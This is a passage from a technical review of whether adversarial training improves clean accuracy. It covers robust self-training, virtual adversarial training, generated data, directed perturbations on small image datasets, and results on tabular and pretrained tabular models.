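where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. The vector v is the part of the true coefficients that the extra data newly pin down, and w is the part that remains undetermined. The first term is never negative. The second can be, because fitting v may disturb predictions in a direction where the data vary a lot. In the example v is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and w is (0.5, −0.5, 0), so the terms are 2.5 and −4, and the error rises by 1.5.

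Extra data cannot cause this kind of harm if all directions in the data have equal variance, or if the original and extra examples together determine every coefficient. A single extra example is also harmless if the new direction it adds lies along one principal axis of the data. In the three-feature case, adding a second extra example with features (1, 0, 0) would reduce the error to zero, which is the linear counterpart of filling in the missing steps.

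The same analysis applies to the staircase, because a spline is a linear model on transformed inputs. Broad features of the curve, such as its overall trend, affect predictions everywhere and so have high variance, while the level stretch around one step affects few predictions. Fitting a few of those stretches exactly, with as little bending as possible, distorts the trend. Raghunathan and colleagues also proved that a large increase in error requires a true solution with much larger coefficients than the ordinary fit. This agrees with the level-line case, where the true function was simple and robustness did not increase error.

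Neural networks do not follow the smallest-coefficient rule exactly, so the formula can't be used to predict what happens on a given image dataset. But it does show that adversarial training can still do harm when every perturbed example is labelled accurately.

### Labels from an ordinary model

On the staircase, sampling more steps removes the harm, and the new points do not need labels. The straight line from ordinary training already predicts the right output at step 9, so it can label a new input there for use in adversarial training. This method is robust self-training, which several groups proposed in 2019 to improve robustness. An ordinary model is trained on the labelled data and used to label a larger unlabelled set, and adversarial training then uses both sets. In the simulations, 1,000 unlabelled points were enough to bring the clean error close to that of ordinary training.

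The three-feature example shows why robust self-training works. With plenty of unlabelled data, the method can find coefficients that fit both examples while keeping predictions as close as possible to the ordinary model's. The second feature varies more than the first, so changing its coefficient alters predictions more, and the method mostly changes the first coefficient instead. The result is (0.9, 0.1, 2), with an error of 0.1, compared with 1 for the ordinary model and 2.5 for the plain fit to both examples. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in noise-free linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model that supplied the labels, and its robust error is equally low.

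For CIFAR-10 they used 500,000 unlabelled images from a large web collection, with one network architecture and a radius of 8/255:

| Method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD training | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
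| Robust self-training with TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

PGD training had lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points, and robust self-training recovered 4.5 of them. With TRADES, it recovered 5.7 of the 11.2 points lost, so it regained a little over half in both cases. But this comparison overstates the method's benefit, because ordinary self-training reached 96.4% with the same unlabelled images, 4.6 points above robust self-training with PGD.

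At smaller radii, robust self-training had higher clean accuracy than ordinary training. On a smaller network, ordinary training reached 94.6%. At a radius of 2/255, adversarial training reached 92.7% and robust self-training reached 95.2%. At 1/255, they reached 94.2% and 95.6%. Robust self-training's gains over ordinary training are smaller than the 1.2 points that unlabelled images alone added on the larger network, so the perturbations may have contributed nothing to clean accuracy.

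Robust self-training improved on plain adversarial training by about three times as much on small labelled subsets as on large ones, so it helps most where the staircase account predicts the most harm. It also helped with rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts, which do not reduce clean accuracy even under plain adversarial training. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%. Using one random rotation instead of the worst of ten gave 95.1% and 95.8% respectively, so searching for the worst case did not improve clean accuracy.

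### Virtual adversarial training

An older method uses unlabelled data without assigning labels first. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, look for the small perturbation that most changes the model's own prediction, whatever that prediction is, and penalise the change:

loss on labelled examples + α × average over all examples of D(prediction at x, prediction at x + r)

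D measures the difference between two sets of class probabilities, and r is the perturbation of Euclidean length ε that makes D largest. The penalty does not use labels, so it can apply to every example in the dataset. Miyato and colleagues kept α at 1 and tuned only ε.

FGSM's straight-line estimate cannot find r because the difference D has its minimum, zero, at r = 0, so its gradient there is also zero. The worst direction is instead the one in which D curves most, and a matrix H describes this curvature. Computing H for an image would be far too slow, so the algorithm moves a tiny distance from x in a random direction and computes the gradient of D at that point, which is approximately proportional to H times the random direction. This multiplication stretches the direction most along the axis of greatest curvature. If the curvatures along two axes are 9 and 1, a random direction of (0.6,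 0.8) becomes (5.4, 0.8), or (0.99, 0.15) after rescaling to length 1. One such step was enough in practice, and training with it takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

With few labels, the penalty works by moving the decision boundary out of dense regions. If the boundary cuts through a cluster of unlabelled points, small perturbations change many predictions and the penalty is high. The penalty falls when the whole cluster gets one label, which usually comes from the few labelled points inside it. This resembles the boundary-length penalty in two-class theory, except that unlabelled points help show where the data are dense. If the classes did not form separate clusters, the method would spread wrong labels.

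Miyato and colleagues compared it with a version that applies random perturbations of the same length. The figures are error rates on clean test images:

| Dataset | Labelled examples | Random perturbation | Virtual adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 1.58% | 1.27% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 18.56% | 14.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 6.30% | 5.81% |

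The worst-case direction beat the random one every time, by a wide margin with 100 labelled digits. A larger network and an extra term that favours confident predictions reduced the errors to 4.28% on SVHN and 13.15% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels.

The last row is relevant even when every example has a label. With dropout alone, the same network had an error of 6.67%, so a worst-case penalty improved clean accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. In the experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, PGD training reduced clean accuracy on that dataset at every radius. Several differences could explain the contrast. Miyato and colleagues chose the radius for clean accuracy, kept the clean loss in the objective, and required only that predictions stay the same under perturbation, not that they match a label with full confidence. They also tested adversarial training with labels on full MNIST. The error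 there was 1.11% without either method, 0.71% with label-based Euclidean perturbations and 0.64% with virtual ones.

The benefit disappears at a radius meant for defence. Raghunathan and colleagues cite an extension of the method that used the same 500,000 unlabelled images at a radius of 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 83.2%, lower than PGD training achieved without unlabelled images. They argue that agreement between a point and its perturbed copy is not enough, and that the predictions must also stay close to those of an accurate ordinary model.

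Later methods for improving clean accuracy with few labels dropped the search for a worst-case perturbation. *FixMatch* (2020) describes one of the most successful. It still trains the network to give matching predictions for two versions of an unlabelled image, but both versions come from ordinary augmentation, as the formulas in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime via Adaptively Weighted Regularization* (2023) show. If the model is confident about a mildly altered copy, its prediction becomes the label for a heavily altered one. With four labelled images per class, 40 in all, the error on CIFAR-10 was 11.39%, compared with 13.15% for virtual adversarial training with 4,000 labels. The networks and augmentation differ, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the perturbations. FixMatch's result also depended heavily on which 40 images had labels.

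### Generated training images

Unlabelled images from the right distribution are not always available, and since 2021 researchers have increasingly generated them. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) uses robust self-training, but takes the extra images from a generative model instead of the web. The model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images, and an ordinary classifier labelled its output. Robust accuracy rose from 57.1% to 66.1%, slightly above the best earlier result with real additional images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) reached 70.7% with a better diffusion model, a type of generator that turns random noise into an image step by step.

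Clean accuracy rose too. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, compare results on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255:

| Generated images | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
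| 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 50 million | Vision transformer | 94.35% | 71.31% |

The networks and training times differ between rows, but most of the gain comes from the first million images. Huang and colleagues also trained the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal features. This raised clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18% without generated images, and from 94.35% to 95.13% with 50 million. The last figure is close to the 95.2% that ordinary training reached in 2019, but it comes from a different network trained on a thousand times as many images.

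The generator learns from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier, so its images contain no new observations. They probably help by filling the space between the photographs, as the unlabelled points did on the staircase. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) supports this explanation with networks whose robustness is mathematically guaranteed. Generated images helped most where the gap between training and test accuracy had been widest, and one, five or ten million of them nearly closed that gap. Removing dropout and similar regularisers then improved the results further. In the 2021 experiments, even crude images, sampled at random from a bell curve fitted to the training data, raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points. These results don't establish that a generator trained on a few hundred examples would be good enough.

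More images bring diminishing returns. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), the most robust CIFAR-10 network used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach 74% robust accuracy. The same trend points to a ceiling near 90%, at about a billion times as much computation. Robust models also still have lower clean accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison average 93.65%, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model, which has a different architecture.

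*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) attributes the ceiling partly to perturbed images that also fool people. The perturbation has changed the correct answer for those images, so more data cannot remove this part of the ceiling. The staircase rules out such cases by construction.

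## Recognising partly hidden or darkened objects from few images

With few training images, adversarial training can lower robust accuracy as well as clean accuracy. Clarysse and colleagues found this with perturbations that hide or degrade the object to be recognised.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the adversary can place a black square of 2 by 2 pixels anywhere in the 32-by-32-pixel image. Each picture in Waterbirds, the other main dataset, shows a bird cut out of one photograph and pasted onto an unrelated background, and the network has to tell water birds from land birds. Two adversaries change only the bird. One can darken or brighten it by up to 30% of the full brightness range, and the other can blur it over up to 15 pixels, as if it had moved during the exposure.

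People can still recognise the partly hidden or darkened object, so the original label stays correct and the perturbations are called consistent. Clarysse and colleagues also call them directed, because they use the allowed change to remove information that identifies the class. The usual small changes to every pixel exploit the weaknesses of a particular network and need not make the object harder for a person to see.

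### One useful coordinate and 999 useless ones

The theory behind the finding concerns a linear classifier. The first coordinate of each input is +r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and the remaining d − 1 coordinates contain only random noise. The adversary can change the first coordinate by up to ε, which is less than r/2. A classifier that uses only this coordinate is always right, with or without perturbation, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict, just as on the staircase.

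The noise can also separate the training examples if there are fewer examples than noise coordinates. Some weighted sum of the noise coordinates will then, by chance, be positive for every training example of one class and negative for every example of the other. Let γ be the largest margin such a sum can achieve when its weight vector has Euclidean length 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, γ is roughly √((d − 1)/n) for n examples, so the noise looks more useful when the sample is smaller.

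Gradient descent on the logistic loss, if it runs long enough, converges to the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. The signal adds r/2 to the margin per unit of weight and the noise adds γ, and the maximum-margin boundary weights them in that proportion. Adversarial training moves every training example towards the true boundary by ε along the first coordinate. The signal then adds only r/2 − ε, while the noise still adds γ, so

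signal weight : noise weight = (r − 2ε) : 2γ

As ε grows, the classifier relies less on the signal and the boundary tilts away from the true one.

Suppose r is 12 and there are 50 examples with 1,000 coordinates each, so γ is about 4.47. Ordinary training weights signal and noise in the ratio 12:8.9. Adversarial training with a radius of 4.5 changes this to 3:8.9, which increases the angle between the learned boundary and the true one from 37 to 71 degrees.

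With the ordinary weights, new examples of the positive class score 12 × 6 = 72 on average. Noise unrelated to the label gives the score a standard deviation of 8.9. The worst perturbation subtracts 12 × 4.5 = 54 and leaves 18, about two standard deviations above zero. With the adversarially trained weights, the average score is 3 × 6 = 18. The worst perturbation subtracts 13.5 and leaves 4.5, or half a standard deviation. Adversarial training cuts both the average score and the perturbation's effect to a quarter, but the noise stays as large as before.

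| Training radius | Signal weight (noise weight 8.9) | Clean error | Robust error at radius 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | almost 0 | 2.2% |
| 1.5 | 9 | almost 0 | 6.6% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.003% | 15.7% |
| 4.5 | 3 | 2.2% | 30.7% |

These figures use an approximate γ, which may be off by a little more than 1 in either direction, but that would not change the conclusion. If γ were 3.5, adversarial training would raise robust error from 0.5% to 26%. If γ were 5.5, it would raise robust error from 5% to 34%.

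Clarysse and colleagues proved that in this problem robust error rises with the training radius whenever there are fewer examples than noise coordinates. Adversarial training does the most damage when ordinary training can still find the signal. With 10,000 coordinates and the same 50 examples, ordinary training already has a robust error of 26%, and adversarial training raises it to 44%, a smaller increase than before.

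Here, adversarial training penalises only the linear model's useful weight. In the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, the penalty removed the weak features instead, which helped when the sample was small. If the adversary in the present problem could move the whole input by a Euclidean distance of ε, every boundary would lose the same margin, and the maximum-margin boundary would not move. But the harm can also occur when the attack is not confined in advance to the useful coordinate. Clarysse and colleagues extended the theorem to small perturbations with a limit on the sum of the absolute changes. The adversary then does best by putting the entire change on the coordinate with the largest weight, which is the signal.

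### Twenty bird pictures

For Waterbirds, Clarysse and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so it needed few new images to tell the two kinds of bird apart. Even with the smallest samples, its clean error after ordinary training was below 10%. When the adversary could change the lighting, adversarial training raised robust error with fewer than about 200 training images and lowered it with more. For motion blur, it hurt with 20 images but helped with 50. Under the lighting changes, adversarial training also went from harmful to helpful for VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 as the sample grew.

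To see where the harm came from, they compared robust error with two other quantities:

robust error ≤ clean error + susceptibility

Susceptibility is the share of test examples for which some allowed perturbation changes the prediction, whether or not the original prediction was correct. Clean error and susceptibility can add up to more than the robust error because an example that is both misclassified and susceptible counts in each. With 20 images, adversarial training lowered susceptibility slightly but raised clean error by much more. With large samples, susceptibility fell by more than clean error rose.

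The linear example with r = 12 does not follow this pattern, since susceptibility rises from 2% to 31% along with robust error. The pattern appears when the signal is weaker. If r is 6 and both radii are 2.5, adversarial training lowers susceptibility from 37% to 21%, but it raises clean error from 2% to 37% and robust error from 37% to 48%. The classifier changes its answers less often because it relies less on the signal and more on chance patterns in the sample.

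Poor tuning does not explain the result. Each method used the learning rate and weight decay that gave it the lowest robust error on held-out images. Clarysse and colleagues also tried early stopping, which uses the network saved when its held-out robust error was lowest. With 20 images and changes in lighting, this narrowed the gap, but robust error was still 33.5% with adversarial training and 29.1% with ordinary training.

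The theorem applies only when there are fewer training examples than noise coordinates, and in that case adversarial training always does harm. It could therefore explain the results with 20 images, but not the benefit with several hundred.

### Masked CIFAR-10 images and hand gestures

The black squares on CIFAR-10 had the same effect. Clarysse and colleagues trained four networks on 500 images, 50 from each class:

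| Network | Training | Clean error | Robust error | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 44% | 64% | 50% |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 52% | 66% | 40% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 45% | 62% | 47% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 53% | 68% | 45% |
| VGG-11 | Ordinary | 40% | 55% | 43% |
| VGG-11 | Adversarial | 48% | 63% | 34% |
| VGG-16 | Ordinary | 41% | 60% | 48% |
| VGG-16 | Adversarial | 50% | 65% | 42% |

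Adversarial training reduced the gap between robust and clean error by six points for ResNet-34 and not at all for VGG-11. It also raised clean error by eight or nine points for every network. Even with ordinary training, the networks here misclassified at least 40% of clean images, so they were much further from usable than those trained on Waterbirds. On larger subsets, adversarial training again lowered robust error.

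Searching more thoroughly for the worst square increased both clean and robust error. Trying every position would be too slow during training, so the algorithm shortlists the positions where the input gradient is largest and picks the most damaging of those. A longer shortlist reduced susceptibility, but by less than it raised clean error. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, by contrast, training had failed with the weaker search, FGSM.

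The experiment closest to the theory used logistic regression to tell two hand gestures apart in near-infrared images. It had far fewer training images (300) than pixels per image (40,000). The training images came from ten people and the test images from ten others. Robust error rose with the size of the black square used in training. Because the classifier is linear, Clarysse and colleagues could display its weights as a picture, which showed that adversarial training had moved weight from the hand to the background.

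### Perturbations that do not target the object

The rise in robust error seems to be specific to directed perturbations. Clarysse and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds experiment with ordinary perturbations, using a Euclidean radius of 0.2 and a maximum-norm radius of 2/255. Adversarial training improved robust accuracy in both cases, even with very few images. Under the maximum norm, however, ordinary training already had a robust error of 100%, so adversarial training could not have increased it.

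These perturbations also increased clean error, so the Waterbirds results are discouraging for someone who wants adversarial training only as a regulariser, whichever perturbation is used. The results do not rule out a benefit at smaller radii, because the training was aimed at robustness and the network was pretrained on ImageNet, which leaves less overfitting to correct than training from scratch.

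Clarysse and colleagues suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that with few examples it may be better not to train on perturbations that remove a lot of class information, even if they will occur in use. This goes against the usual advice to train on the perturbations one expects. They also doubt, again without testing it, that standard remedies such as robust self-training or a separate radius for each example would help, because a directed perturbation weakens every relevant feature at once.

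*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up involving two of the same researchers, examined direction more systematically. It compared adversarial training with certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. The adversary could move along a growing number of random directions within a fixed radius, which let it move more directly towards the true boundary. As the number of directions grew, certified training fell further behind adversarial training, by up to 15 points in clean error and 5 in robust error on CIFAR-10. However, extra directions also enlarge the perturbation set, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of direction. It also has no comparison with ordinary training, so it cannot confirm the small-sample result.

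### Later experiments with masks

Training on masked images has worked well on larger datasets, particularly for a defence called PatchCleanser. It protects against stickers and other patches by classifying many copies of an image, each with one or two regions blacked out. The masks are large enough that at least one covers the patch wherever it is. If every masked copy of a clean image gets the right label, no patch of the given size can change the final answer, and the image counts as certified.

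PatchCleanser's classifier was originally trained on random masks. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) replaced these with approximately worst-case masks. Their algorithm finds the mask that raises the loss most, keeps it in place, and then finds the second mask that raises the loss most. With 36 masks, this takes 71 evaluations per image, compared with 666 for every pair. Certified accuracy rose from 58.1% to 62.3% on ImageNet and also improved on smaller datasets such as CIFAR-10. These masks are directed perturbations and much larger than the 2-by-2 squares, so the result agrees with the finding that worst-case training helps when there is enough data.

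Traffic signs are a harder case because a single mask can hide the number that distinguishes one speed limit from another. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, trained on 26,640 images of 43 kinds of sign. A small network with ordinary training misclassified about 3% of images when a mask was near the border, but 50% to 59% when it was over the centre. They then trained on random pairs of masks, chosen to cover the centre often. The certified accuracy of a ResNet-50 rose from 4.8% to 60.0%, while its clean accuracy without the defence fell from 99.2% to 97.9%. They trained each network only once. They also did not try worst-case masks, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of searching for the worst mask from the effect of masking in general.

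The clearest counterexample for clean accuracy is *AdvMask*, by Yang, Li and colleagues (2022). Before the main training begins, their method uses an already trained network to find the few pixels in each image where small changes are enough to alter the prediction. It then covers squares centred on some of these pixels. They tested it on the Oxford Flower dataset, which has 102 classes with 40 to 258 images each:

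| Training images | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 80.20% |
| Random squares (Cutout) | 88.53% |
| Regular grid of squares (GridMask) | 90.19% |
| Squares on sensitive pixels (AdvMask) | 91.57% |

Hiding parts of the flower clearly helped, although most of the gain did not depend on where the squares were. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, AdvMask beat random squares with all five networks tested, usually by less than a point. Yang and colleagues report the best of several runs on these two datasets, which makes these small differences hard to interpret.

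AdvMask uses an adversarial search to decide where to place the squares, but it does not train on the worst case, because the sensitive pixels stay the same throughout training and the squares are selected and sized at random. A limit on overlap keeps the squares from merging and hiding the whole flower, and at least a fifth of the images remain unmasked. These restrictions may be why it avoids the harm that Clarysse and colleagues found, but its datasets were also much larger than 20 or 500 images. The shape of the mask also mattered. When Yang and colleagues covered only the sensitive pixels, the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.28% to 92.96%, whereas covering squares around them raised it to 96.23%.

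## Neural networks on forty tabular datasets

Most of the image experiments compared adversarial training with ordinary training, but someone who only wants to reduce overfitting also needs to know whether dropout or another low-compute regulariser would work better. In *Well-tuned Simple Nets Excel on Tabular Datasets*, Kadra, Hutter and colleagues (2021) tested FGSM training alongside twelve other regularisers on 40 classification tables of 452 to 416,188 rows.

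Every network had the same nine layers of 512 units and the same starting learning rate, so that only the regularisers differed. Kadra and colleagues split each table once, into 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test rows. For each table, a search program tried different combinations of regularisers for up to four days, kept the one with the best validation result, and retrained the network on the combined training and validation rows. The score was balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. With two classes, a network that gives every row the same label scores 50%.

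Four of the 13 regularisers alter the training rows. Mixup averages two rows and their labels, CutMix replaces some of a row's values with another row's, cutout blanks some columns, and FGSM training perturbs the row to raise the loss. The software allowed only one of these four at a time.

The chosen combination beat the unregularised network on 35 of the 40 tables, dropout alone on 30, and XGBoost, a widely used gradient-boosting program, on 26. On the smallest table, which has 452 rows and 280 columns of data on irregular heartbeats, balanced accuracy rose from 38.0% to 61.5%. FGSM training probably contributed little to that gain, since it reached only 38.8% by itself. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, reached 53.4%, and a variant with randomly mixed parallel branches reached 55.6%. The rarest class in this table has only two rows, so a single test row can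 change the score by several points.

Four of the five tables on which the combination did worse than no regularisation have fewer than 6,000 rows. The search could switch every regulariser off, so on these tables it probably chose worse settings because of chance results in a small validation set.

### FGSM training and its rivals

Kadra and colleagues also tried each regulariser alone. Counting the tables on which it beat the unregularised network gives:

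| Regulariser | 18 tables with up to 10,000 rows | 22 larger tables |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM training | 11 | 5 |
| Weight decay | 7 | 18 |
| Dropout | 11 | 19 |
| Cutout | 10 | 18 |
| Mixup | 12 | 17 |
| CutMix | 12 | 20 |

On the smaller tables, FGSM training won about as often as its rivals. Its largest gain was on a table with 1,080 rows and 857 columns, where balanced accuracy rose from 87.5% to 92.6%, although CutMix reached 95.4% there. The average gain on the smaller tables was 0.5 points and the median was 0.1. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because if wins and losses were equally likely, at least 11 wins in 18 would occur about a quarter of the time.

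The results on the larger tables are harder to attribute to chance. FGSM training did worse than no regularisation on 16 of the 22 and tied on one. The average drop was about 0.5 points, excluding one extreme case. That case was a table of truck failures with 98% of its rows in one class, where balanced accuracy fell from 87.8% to 50.0%. Cutout also scored 50.0% on this table, so the failure was not specific to worst-case perturbations.

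The benefit on small tables and harm on large ones match the pattern that Tsipras and colleagues reported for images. But the search could adjust the strength of dropout, mixup and weight decay for each table, while FGSM training had no adjustable setting. In linear regression, the radius that adversarial training needs shrinks as the sample grows, and on CIFAR-10 the critical radius also fell with more images. A fixed radius could therefore be about right for 1,000 rows and too large for 100,000. The results do not rule out a benefit from a smaller radius on the larger tables.

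FGSM training was the best of the four row-altering methods on only one table, which contains 5,404 speech sounds. It scored 88.0%, compared with 86.6% for the combination the search picked. Each combination could include only one of the four methods, and the search usually had a better option than FGSM training, so the success of the combinations is not evidence for adversarial training. Each table had only one split, so even the individual comparisons are uncertain.

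### What a radius means in a table

All the pixels in an image share a unit, so one perturbation radius can apply to all of them. The columns of a table may hold dollars, percentages and dates, so how much a given radius can change each value depends on how its column was scaled.

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, used a radius of 0.1 on about 396,000 loans from the American company Lending Club, after scaling each column to run from 0 to 1. Kadra and colleagues instead divided each column by its standard deviation. Applied to the raw loan data, a radius of 0.1 would allow these changes:

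| Column | Scaled by range | Scaled by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | $3,950 | $836 |
| Interest rate | 2.57 points | 0.45 points |
| Annual income | $870,658 | $6,164 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 1,000 points | 1.8 points |

The range depends on the two most extreme rows. One applicant with an income of $8.7 million can make the perturbation so large that every other income becomes almost irrelevant. Niewzwaag and colleagues removed implausible values before scaling, so their perturbations would have been smaller than the most extreme ones here. Scaling by the standard deviation is less sensitive to outliers but still allows the same dollar change for every applicant. A change of $6,164 is 14% of a $45,000 income and 7% of a $90,000 income.

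Categories pose a different problem because software usually codes a feature such as loan purpose as a set of columns, with a 1 for the stated purpose and a 0 for the others. Changing these values by 0.1 might describe a loan that is nine-tenths for a car and one-tenth for a wedding. Niewzwaag and colleagues avoided such rows by setting the gradient to zero for these columns. They did the same for everything an applicant cannot change, which left only income, debt-to-income ratio and two measures of revolving credit to perturb.

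That choice suits a lender who worries about dishonest applicants. For a regulariser, it matters more whether the change leaves the correct label unchanged, and a person with a much higher income may be more likely to repay. It would make more sense to perturb each column by roughly its measurement error, whether or not an applicant could falsify it.

Scores on perturbed rows are a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary ones. Niewzwaag and colleagues measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. A network with ordinary training scored 0.906 on unperturbed loans. After training on FGSM or PGD perturbations, the same kind of network scored up to 0.980 on perturbed loans. Perturbation should make loans harder to classify, so the network had probably learned to use the perturbation itself to predict the class, as Mądry and colleagues'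 FGSM-trained network seems to have done on CIFAR-10. Niewzwaag and colleagues report that training on a mixture of attacks preserved performance on unperturbed loans.

Columns also constrain one another. The monthly instalment on a loan follows from the amount, the interest rate and the term, so changing only one of these four values produces a loan that cannot exist. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) collects such rules for five tables. In its table of web addresses, the host name cannot be longer than the whole address. Its table of network traffic has 360 rules for 756 columns.

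A ball around a row ignores these rules, and most of the points in it may be impossible rows. On the web addresses, an attack that ignored the rules left one network with 82.5% accuracy on phishing sites, because an impossible row counts as a failed attack. An attack that followed the rules cut accuracy to 8.9%. These figures measure robustness, and it remains unclear how much training on impossible rows affects clean accuracy. Such training could waste some of the network's flexibility on regions that contain no data, or it could be harmless because no data falls there.

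### Collapses on a loan table

Simonetto and colleagues trained five network designs on each table, with and without adversarial training. Their main results seem to show that adversarial training improved one design on Lending Club loans and ruined two others. However, those accuracies cover only the class under attack, which here is the loans that were not repaid. The appendix adds the accuracy on all loans and the AUC:

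| Network | Accuracy on unrepaid loans | Accuracy on all loans | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% → 73.9% | 63.3% → 59.0% | 0.717 → 0.711 |
| RLN | 68.3% → 69.5% | 64.1% → 62.8% | 0.719 → 0.716 |
| VIME | 67.0% → 65.5% | 64.5% → 65.1% | 0.714 → 0.713 |
| STG | 66.4% → 15.6% | 64.6% → 78.8% | 0.709 → 0.679 |
| TabNet | 67.4% → 0% | 65.6% → 79.9% | 0.722 → 0.656 |

TabTransformer's apparent gain came from labelling more loans as bad, which lowered its overall accuracy. TabNet labelled every loan as repaid. This raised its overall accuracy to 79.9%, because about 80% of the loans were repaid, but it identified none of the bad loans.

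AUC does not depend on the classification threshold. TabNet's AUC of 0.656 means that it still ranked loans better than chance, even though all its scores had moved to the same side of the threshold. Changing the threshold would repair that part of the collapse, but it would not recover the information about the loans lost when AUC fell from 0.722 to 0.656.

On a table of intensive-care patients, TabNet made the opposite error and predicted death for almost everyone. This raised its accuracy on patients who died from 79.8% to 98.4%, but lowered its accuracy on all patients from 77.7% to 10.4%.

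Simonetto and colleagues do not explain these collapses. They investigated a different collapse, after training on synthetic loans, and found nothing unusual in the synthetic data. The two-class theory suggests a possible cause, since giving every input the same label can be the best robust answer when the classes overlap and the radius is large. But TabTransformer, RLN and VIME did not collapse on the loans. TabNet also caught at most 4% of unrepaid loans after ordinary training on a mix of real and synthetic rows, whichever of six methods generated the synthetic rows. So changes to the training data, including worst-case perturbations, seem to disrupt TabNet easily.

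Even without the collapses, the results show little sign of a benefit. The appendix gives AUC for all five designs on four of the tables, and adversarial training lowered it in 19 of the 20 cases. For TabTransformer, RLN and VIME, no drop was larger than 0.007. The only gain was 0.006, for TabTransformer on network traffic.

CutMix did no better in this setting, lowering AUC in 18 of the 20 cases when used with ordinary training, although Kadra and colleagues had found it the most reliable single regulariser. Simonetto and colleagues had already tuned their networks for AUC, which may have left little overfitting for either method to remove. Three of the four tables were also large. The fourth, smaller table has 11,430 web addresses, but adversarial training lowered AUC on it for every network design.

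### Pretrained tabular models

Since 2025, it has no longer been necessary to train a separate network for many small tables. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) describes the new approach, in which a model trains once on a large and varied collection of tables and then handles new ones without retraining. The model takes as input the new table's labelled rows, called the context, and the rows to be classified, and predicts the missing labels in a single pass.

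The best-known example, TabPFN, was pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), it averaged 0.854 on 49 unaltered classification tables, against 0.828 for XGBoost. Its weights do not adapt to the new table, so they cannot overfit it in the usual way. Pretraining has already done much of what a regulariser does for an ordinary network.

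*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tested the second version of TabPFN on three of the tables in the earlier benchmark. Using at most 10,000 rows as context, TabPFN reached an AUC of 0.992 on web addresses, compared with 0.986 for the best of the five ordinarily trained networks, and 0.882 on intensive-care patients, compared with 0.874. On the loans, where those networks could learn from 915,000 rows, TabPFN scored 0.712 and the best network 0.722.

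Djilani and colleagues then tried two forms of adversarial training on TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL. The first sets aside some labelled rows, perturbs them, and updates the model's weights to predict their labels correctly. The second keeps the weights fixed and gradually replaces rows in the context with perturbed copies that keep their original labels. Each perturbation starts from the original row, so repeated rounds cannot push a copy beyond the radius.

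Neither form had much effect on clean performance. Across both models and all three tables, AUC changed by between −0.004 and +0.001 when training used the stronger attack. Perturbing the context had a much larger effect on robustness, raising TabPFN's accuracy on attacked unrepaid loans from 9.0% to 41.2%. Updating the weights raised it only to 12.0%, which may be partly because the learning rate was very low.

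In *Robust Tabular Foundation Models*, Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2025) did improve clean performance by applying the min-max objective to the program that generates synthetic training tables. The inner maximisation chooses the program's settings, such as the number of columns or the share of categories, and the outer minimisation trains TabPFN on the resulting tables. The individual rows are not perturbed, so their labels stay correct.

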